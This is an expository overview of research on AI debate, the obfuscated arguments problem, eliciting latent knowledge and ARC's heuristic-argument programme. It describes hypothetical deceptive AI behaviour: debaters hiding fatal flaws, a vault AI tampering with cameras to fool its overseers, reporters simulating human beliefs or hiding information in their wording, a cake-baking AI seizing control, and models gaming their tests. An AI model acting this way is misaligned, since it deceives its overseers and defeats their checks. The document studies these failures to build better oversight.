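# Research strategy for AI debate after the obfuscated arguments problem

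## AI debate and the problem found in 2020

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, a person judges which of them won, and the verdict is the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI.

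Developers need such methods because they train models by rewarding good behaviour, so somebody has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can show the model what to do. For others, a person can't demonstrate the task but can recognise success; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Judging becomes harder when the work has flaws too subtle for the person to notice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, uses the example of drafting laws. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, wrote laws for New York State in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice. Before anyone could trust a law drafted by a language model, expert lawyers would have to check the whole text for similar phrases, and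 all that work would provide the reward for only one training example. A second model, equally good at law and rewarded for catching the trick, could point the lawyers to the phrase that matters.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can take the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

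The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Where the claim holds, telling the truth is the winning strategy, and two copies of a model might learn it by playing against each other, much as programs learned Go.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One model submits a large change to a codebase and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function and defends it. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library call behaves differently from what the coder claims. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production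 system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every objection to it and every reply. A debate can be short because it follows a single path from the trunk to one leaf. The judge relies on the debaters to choose that path well. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out.

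### What a weak judge can decide

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can describe how far an AI's help could extend what a judge can decide. In this model, an algorithm H stands in for the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Unaided, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI can give H a proposed solution to check, H can handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

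Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice wins with best play exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some x that survives every possible y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE: every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it has to run. Perfect play in a Go game with a limit on turns is in PSPACE. So is counting an exponentially large collection of objects, provided each one is easy to check. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer.

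In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge need only inspect a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length therefore adds only a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered theirs as an analogy and listed many concerns about debate in practice, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to follow a long debate even if each step is simple. They reported only one experiment, a small one. A neural network shown six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, the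 honest one won 88.9% of the time.

### One recursive debate, step by step

In a recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the argument continues on one of those. *Writeup*, an early 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI, uses a small example about prime numbers. The example follows, with the steps filled in.

1. The question is how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater says 8, which is right. The dishonest one says 9.
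2. The dishonest debater has to say where the 9 come from, and claims 5 primes up to 10 and 4 more from 11 to 20. The honest debater knows that the second count is correct and challenges the first.
3. The dishonest debater splits again: 3 primes up to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10. The 3 is correct (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater challenges the 2.
4. The judge looks at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules against the dishonest debater.

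Each split forces the liar to put the extra prime in one part or another, and the honest debater follows it down until the judge can see it. The 2018 paper describes the same game for all numbers up to 2^n. Halving the range each time takes n rounds, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion lasts about 40 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether a single number is prime.

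But to steer that debate, the honest debater has to know in every round which half contains the false count. This is easy when the range goes up to 20. When it goes up to 2^n, the best known algorithm for the exact count takes about 2^(n/2) steps, according to Irving and colleagues, which is impractical for large n. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the same criticism of the 2018 framework in general, because its honest strategy may need an exponential number of steps.

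### What happened with human debaters

In the second half of 2019 the OpenAI team began testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. Debaters who understood a physics problem stood in for powerful AI systems, and a judge who did not understand it stood in for the human supervisor. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The problems were short, tricky ones from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the bar that high because a small statistical edge would not have convinced them that honesty had a systematic advantage.

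Free-form debates fell well short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking their own, and they steered the conversation away from the weak points in their case. The team responded with a fixed structure in which debaters state explicit claims, raise explicit objections and then continue on one disputed point.

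That made the next trick easier to see. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. "Its" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but it does not follow that the water spills. An increase for the ice and air together would make the water spill, but no such increase happens. Whichever step of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step correct.

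The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of a debater, saved when the debater made a statement, about what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't adjust its meaning to avoid the attack. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater learns which half of the argument is false and can challenge that half. If they vary, the honest debater can show the judge two that conflict. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team had them go back and replay a debate when an answer was surprising. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to write out and check. Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice.

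The last problem in their report was still unsolved. Barnes debated both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from each pipe, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But a plausible argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, gave the opposite answer, and Barnes could not find the mistake in it.

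### Obfuscated arguments

By December 2020 the main result, reported by Barnes and Christiano in *Debate update*, was that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The term "obfuscated argument" has come to mean an argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. As Barnes and Christiano describe it, a few bad steps are enough to invalidate the conclusion, the argument is too large for anyone to find those steps by chance, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge's beliefs also matter, because if the honest debater could show that any flaw in such an argument would have been found by now, failing to find one would be some evidence that the argument is sound.

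Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument is simple, and clearest in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater must defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the implication if A is true, or the first assertion if A is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements that are also about as likely to be true as false. This gives four subclaims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 subclaims and still only one is false.

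Cross-examination does not help here. It catches a debater who knows where the argument's weak point is and keeps changing the argument to move it, but a debater using an obfuscated argument can commit to every word in advance.

The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments with many steps that must all hold, because honest arguments look like that too. Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest arguments for comparison, and these already had around 30 claims with less than half of each expanded. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A dishonest debater can always say that such an argument has an error somewhere.

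The theoretical worry was several years old, and Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with it. They added the observation that people debating in ordinary language could produce these arguments frequently, and as far as they could tell, for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence was mostly argument trees that the team built and inspected itself. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano were also less sure that obfuscation added much in free-form debates, where a liar has many other tactics. Their work showed convincingly that the strategy exists, but it did not measure how often the strategy would win.

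### The factoring example

The standard example comes from number theory. Somebody multiplies two very large secret primes to get a number x, and the question is whether x is prime.

The honest debater says no, and can prove it with a fast test. The simplest test of this kind uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is composite without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is quick even for numbers hundreds of digits long. Factoring such a number is far harder, and no polynomial-time method is known for an ordinary computer.

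The dishonest debater says x is prime. In the version in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator paper, the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 1 to x into intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor of x. Say there are ten intervals. There are only two factors, so at least eight of the ten claims are true. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the dishonest debater defends a true statement for the rest of the debate. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten and the honest debater has to guess again, for hundreds of rounds if x has hundreds of digits. To choose correctly every time, the honest debater would have to be able to factor x.

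The judge shouldn't just trust the test, because the liar can make the same complaint about the proof that the test works, claiming that one of its steps is wrong without being able to say which. Every step of the honest proof is correct when checked, but so are almost all of the liar's intervals, so a judge who can check only a few will probably see no difference.

Barnes and Christiano's own version used two intervals and the 2,048-bit number RSA-2048. They did not believe this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the proof about the test is much easier to go through than the search for factors, so any mistake in it would have been found. They were worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no such difference.

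Recent events have cast some doubt on the premise that factoring is hard. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 896-bit RSA-896, although Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for classical computers. Rumours of a much faster method followed in November. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A fast factoring method would invalidate the example but would not solve the problem, because the example could be replaced by any other question where people can prove that a flaw exists but cannot find it.

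### What Barnes and Christiano proposed

Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions that the debater could have verified with its own resources. In complexity terms, debaters restricted to P bring the judge only to a class called MA, where one side writes out a proof of manageable length and a checker who may flip coins verifies it. MA is far below PSPACE, and further still below NEXP. Larger arguments are safe only if they are robust, meaning that it would take many flaws to overturn them, because then a random check has a fair chance of finding one. They believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. An expert can be rightly 90% confident of an answer from long experience and still be unable to write down an argument for it that a layperson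 could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano expected the same limitation to affect amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for an AI.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or for grounds to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each case. For the second direction, they had been considering learning the prior, also called imitative generalization. Roughly, an AI searches for background knowledge, in a form people can read, that would let people make good predictions themselves. They recommended machine learning experiments and theory for this direction over further experiments with people. Barnes discussed imitative generalization as an addition to debate on the podcast AXRP (2021).

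Research since then has taken three directions. Some researchers turned from debate to eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when people cannot check the report. Others kept debate but changed its rules, as in prover-estimator debate, where one side assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims and no longer has to find the false one. Google DeepMind and some others came to treat debate as one safeguard among several, so that other checks might catch a lie the judge misses.

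## Leaving debate for eliciting latent knowledge

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's ultimate goal already went beyond a working debate protocol to a mechanism that would let people "learn anything that a machine learning model knows" from a manageable number of human judgments. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, either by reasoning through it step by step or by learning from data and generalising. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning because a debater can show the judge one step at a time, but a model may have no steps to show for a pattern it learned from millions of examples.

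On AXRP in December 2021, Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower. Nobody can work it out by splitting the question into easier ones, so somebody has to go and look. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, stores many facts of this kind in the network. In principle, a large number of people could retrace that learning by going through all the training data. But debate and amplification split a task into pieces that the trained AI can itself perform, and an AI that knows the tower's height doesn't necessarily know how to find it out. Christiano saw this as a crude upper bound on what such methods can achieve, and added that other people might dispute it.

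The limit could matter a great deal for safety, as Christiano argued in *My research methodology* (2021). Suppose an AI learns to predict camera footage by searching through many possible models of the physical world and keeping one that predicts well. That model also predicts things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search was far too big for the trained AI to repeat or remember, so no debater can break it into pieces for a judge. A developer who refuses to use the model can't compete with those who use it. But using it may lead to a plan in which computers outside the camera's view hack the cameras and show the judges reassuring false footage, and debate gives the judges no way to ask about those computers.

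### Why Christiano changed course

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He told AXRP that he had spent years mostly writing code, and "now I just stare at whiteboards".

What ARC wrote at the time suggests that Christiano left debate mainly because of problems that would remain even if obfuscated arguments were solved. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mention obfuscated arguments only in a footnote, which lists writing about possible obstacles to debate and amplification. They then assume, for the sake of argument, that researchers can overcome all of those obstacles. They explain that Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles and had come to think that the most severe difficulties were "ones that come up even in this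 optimistic case".

### The vault

Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) using the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanisms. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the mechanisms, so an AI runs them.

This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage it expects the camera to show next. People rate examples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating. Many of the resulting plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might keep the robber out, while another might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage could look equally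 good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want people to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

A predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show must have represented the hacking somewhere in its calculations. The obvious way to extract this information is to attach a reporter, an extra set of outputs that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer trains the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in scenarios where people can't be sure.

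Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. Write z for the predictor's internal state, a for the actions, v(z) for the predicted footage and q for the question. The direct translator computes some function T(q, z) and the human simulator computes H(q, a, v(z)). The training set contains only cases that people judge correctly, and in those cases T and H agree. If the vault's AI later finds a way to fool people, T gives "no" and H gives "yes". If the training data contained mistakes, the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator because it would reproduce them.

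To make translation concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. Real networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues saw no reason why the mess would make an honest reporter easier to train.

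### How the debate proposal fails

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that the story is inconsistent or contradicts known facts. If the story holds up, the builder needs a new strategy. The story doesn't have to be likely, but the failure has to be flagrant, meaning that the question is plain, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model evidently has the knowledge to answer correctly. For example, the model might correctly predict that a fake diamond will fool the camera while reporting that the real one is still in the room.

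Debate enters the game as a response to the failure of an earlier proposal. In that proposal, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Training then penalises a reporter that simulates the observer, because its answer is wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, answers correctly, but it still fails once the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

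So the builder proposes to teach people about transistors. AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, do scientific research and explain the results to the operator. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and as capable as their training allows. The operator can then stage tampering that depends on the new physics and label it correctly. Training therefore penalises any reporter that simulates a person without this knowledge.

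The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire knowledge more efficiently than science does. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might need far more computation to train. ARC also wanted any solution to need only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. Within that limit, the assistants may be able to teach the operator only part of what the predictor has learned. A bad reporter that simulates the operator, as improved by debate, then answers every training question correctly but misses any tampering that relies on knowledge the operator still lacks.

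This counterexample is not a proof. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that it would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. It also depends on the limit on how much slower or less capable an aligned system may be. On AXRP, Christiano described other researchers who thought it would be fine for aligned systems to be a little slower or less capable, because people don't want to destroy the world and would be willing to hold off. On that view, the debate proposal has not failed.

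### Later proposals

The next strategy in the report is imitative generalization, the search for background knowledge that people can read. The problem is that the most accurate picture of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. On AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a network that simulates atoms. A person given the whole simulation could tell you where the atoms are but not where the humans are.

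Since better training data did not seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues turned to penalising the human simulator for how it produces its answers. One idea uses the order in which the predictor does its calculations. A direct translator can output that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator also needs the predictor to compute the footage, which might reveal the theft. Penalising this delay should therefore favour the direct translator.

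The breaker imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. The quickest policy is therefore to answer "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty rewards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

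In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) groups about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters that give different answers about two worlds with identical footage, because a human simulator would give the same answers for both. But a bad reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

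A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, on the theory that true answers carry the most useful information. A bad reporter could hide that information in its choice of words. If the rules prevented this, it could sometimes hide the information in made-up details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC was happy with the number and quality of entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

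### Reading knowledge from real models

Experimenters have meanwhile built tools that do much the same job as a reporter. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the closest one, the activation oracle, in 2025. It is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) describes how one works.

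1. The model under inspection reads a prompt, and the experimenter records its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens (words or pieces of words). These are ten lists of numbers, h₁ to h₁₀.
2. The oracle gets its own prompt, with ten placeholder tokens followed by a question. At a chosen layer it has activations r₁ to r₁₀ at the placeholders.
3. The experimenter inserts the direction of each h into the matching r, scaled to the length of r. In a version from 2025, each r becomes r + ‖r‖·h/‖h‖. The designers added the new direction because overwriting r made the numbers at those positions grow about a hundred thousand times larger during training.
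4. The oracle answers the question.

The oracle and the model it inspects are the same chat model with different small add-ons, so they share nearly all their weights. The paper then studies whether an oracle's confidence predicts how often it is right.

Another problem with oracles, reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), is that fine-tuning, or further training, can leave them with blind spots for particular concepts. The paper tests oracles on models that Cywinski and colleagues designed in 2025, each of which has learned to use a secret word internally without ever outputting it. The experimenters know the word, so they can check the oracle's answer. Blind spots are a serious weakness in an auditing tool, because the auditor could take one as evidence that the model has no hidden knowledge.

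*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the separate reader with a second persona trained inside the model. This persona has direct access to the model's internal states. To support this choice, the paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

The older work it builds on used simpler tools. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that language models can represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable. Mallen and Belrose (2024) recovered the right answers from "quirky" models, which had learned to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They used linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activations.

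These results are good evidence that real models hold correct information that their outputs don't reveal, and that people can sometimes get it out with modest tools. They are much weaker evidence about the vault, because in all of these experiments somebody knew the right answer, and the hidden fact was one that people have words for. In such cases a direct translator and a good enough human simulator would give the same answers, so the experimenter can't tell from a high score which of them they have built.

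### What a solution would and would not do

Christiano and colleagues needed honest answers only to plain questions, such as whether the people on camera are really there and unharmed. They thought solving this narrow version of the problem might be enough to make powerful AI safe to deploy. If AI systems keep people safe and leave their options open, people can take their time over harder questions about what they want.

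They illustrate the plan with an AI called Cakey. Its developers train it to bake cakes and score each cake from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, it takes over the world and forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s. To avoid this, the developers would search for instructions that let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. Some of the most useful instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". With a solution to ELK, the developers could learn what the simulation implies about things they care about, such as whether people are alive. The assisted people could then score possible futures, and the developers would train a new AI on those scores.

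The assistants in this plan come from amplification, so the plan also needs something like debate to work. ELK would add access to knowledge that debate can't reach, but would not replace debate.

Even with a perfect version of the plan, the new AI might behave well throughout training and seek power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues expected the techniques that solve ELK to help with this, because in both cases the developer has to find a way to prefer an honest model over a dishonest one with the same training score. Most of their report deals with matching the model's concepts to human ones, and it leaves aside predictors that develop goals of their own. They were unsure whether the matching problem was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

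### Is the worst case solvable?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely go badly wrong under some conditions. Others expected him to make no progress for years and then give up. In *My research methodology*, Christiano himself put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. By the time of the ELK report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case has a solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

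He replied that this was good enough to justify the attempt. In theoretical computer science and mathematics, he argued, people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. If ARC failed, it would probably still find some simple cases in which misalignment looks inevitable, so experimenters would know what to watch for. Christiano and colleagues also feared that methods which work on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to invent new ones. Christiano did not want everyone to do theory. He thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered.

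The weak point in this reply, which he raised himself, is that the problem has no precise statement. Mathematicians can prove that a task is impossible once they have defined it, but in ARC's game people have to judge what counts as a plausible story and what a model "knows". The ELK report reached neither of the outcomes he hoped for. None of its strategies survived the worst case, and according to the report, no one had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

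According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are less worried about ELK tend to believe one of two things. Some expect it to be easy in practice because they think reporters trained on easy questions will be honest on hard ones. Others think developers can rely on weaker AIs, supervised through debate and similar methods, until those AIs help solve the problem. The second group has good reason to keep working on debate, even if ARC is right about its limits.

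ARC itself moved on from designing reporters. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says that ELK had seemed sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models, and notes that ARC had since changed its agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced that he was back as executive director and would focus mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

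## Explaining a network's behaviour with heuristic arguments

Since a bad reporter in the ELK problem can pass every check on its answers, ARC's next idea was to look at the reasons behind an output. The vault's predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there, but after a clever theft it does so because somebody has tampered with the camera. A developer who knew the usual reason for the forecast could check whether it also explains a new one, without having to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

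This approach would require explanations that a computer can find and apply. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, mostly produces informal accounts for people to read, while a formal proof about a large network is probably out of reach. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the kind of reasoning this might use, called a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and a later argument can revise it.

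### Start from independence, then correct

The presumption of independence is the rule that, when making an estimate, one should treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented this rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated in much the same form.

Estimating how often a small circuit outputs 1 shows how a heuristic argument works. The circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gate X outputs 1 if a or b is 1. Gate Y outputs 1 if a or c is 1. The final gate outputs 1 if X and Y both do.

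1. X outputs 0 only when a and b are both 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 3/4. The same goes for Y.
2. If X and Y are independent, both output 1 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or 0.5625.
3. Now somebody points out that both gates read a. If a is 1, each gate's chance of outputting 1 rises from 3/4 to 1. If a is 0, it falls to 1/2. The two chances move together by 1/4, up or down, which gives X and Y a covariance of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
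4. The corrected estimate is 9/16 + 1/16 = 10/16, or 0.625. Going through all eight possible inputs confirms it, since five of them make the circuit output 1.

If Y read the opposite of a, the correction would be −1/16 and the answer 1/2. The first estimate is 9/16 either way, so we have to look at the wiring to tell whether it is too low or too high. We can easily try every case with three inputs but not with a hundred, where a computer could still go through the gates and add up corrections.

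Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure of this kind, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Their main open problem was to find an estimator that accepts the intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones. They listed conditions that any good estimator should meet and proposed circuits as a simple test case. ARC's follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explored the further condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its guesses for circuits like the one above were reliably 1/16 too low, it should already have added 1/16 to them.

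All this would be of limited use if some behaviour had no explanation. ARC relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything wildly unlikely by a simple heuristic estimate has a structural reason. For example, a reversible circuit maps each possible input to a different output. On three bits, the eight inputs can be rearranged in 40,320 ways, so a random circuit should leave them all unchanged about once in 40,320 tries. The chance soon becomes negligible for larger circuits, so if one does leave every input unchanged, there is presumably a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. The principle is an unproved conjecture about mathematics in general.

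### Detecting an unusual reason

ARC calls the check on the vault mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose the vault has two cameras. Like X and Y, they agree far more often than they would if they were independent, because both depend on one thing, in this case the diamond. A developer would first look for an explanation of this agreement across many trusted episodes. In a new episode, the predictor might forecast that both cameras will show the diamond, but only because a piece of code will feed them the same false picture. The old explanation would not account for that agreement, so the system would raise an alarm.

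An unusual reason can be harmless, since the owner may have installed new lights. The deeper difficulty is defining exactly when two outputs have the same reason. ARC's Michael Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that a working method would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking. This idea answers the ELK problem better than any other part of the programme, but it is also the least developed. Nobody had stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it, and Winer could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work. Some colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly postponed work on the idea while it tried to explain ordinary good performance.

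### Estimating very small probabilities

ARC has made more progress on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple plan in which a developer builds a detector C that marks each output of the model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from some distribution D. The developer searches for distributions that make this average high and trains the model to lower it.

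We can measure the average by running the model on random inputs, unless catastrophes are rare. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about three million.

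A good estimate would not remove the need for good supervision. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and the estimate would then accurately reflect the detector's judgments, but those judgments would be wrong. The detector ARC describes is a group of AI systems investigating an output together, so its quality depends on debate or some other method of scalable oversight. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

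In early experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs, Wu and Hilton (2025) found that methods that extrapolate from a network's activations did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling looks for inputs likely to trigger the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that selection. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team then turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights.

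### The matching sampling principle

The theory's target is the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that for anything people can estimate by random sampling, some "mechanistic" method does at least as well with the same computation. A mechanistic estimate is essentially what ARC used to call a heuristic explanation, with a number as its result.

In the full statement, a network with parameters θ takes two inputs, c and x. An estimator G receives θ, a value of c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π that is at most proportional in length to θ. It may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error, averaged over random c, must satisfy

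E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give. ARC added c because otherwise π could just state the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it does not use the tested inputs to draw conclusions about the rest. This looks perverse, but ARC accepts it. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator has to be given that explanation. The rule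 is strict because a model whose goal is to pass its tests could behave well on every input anyone tries and still behave badly on others.

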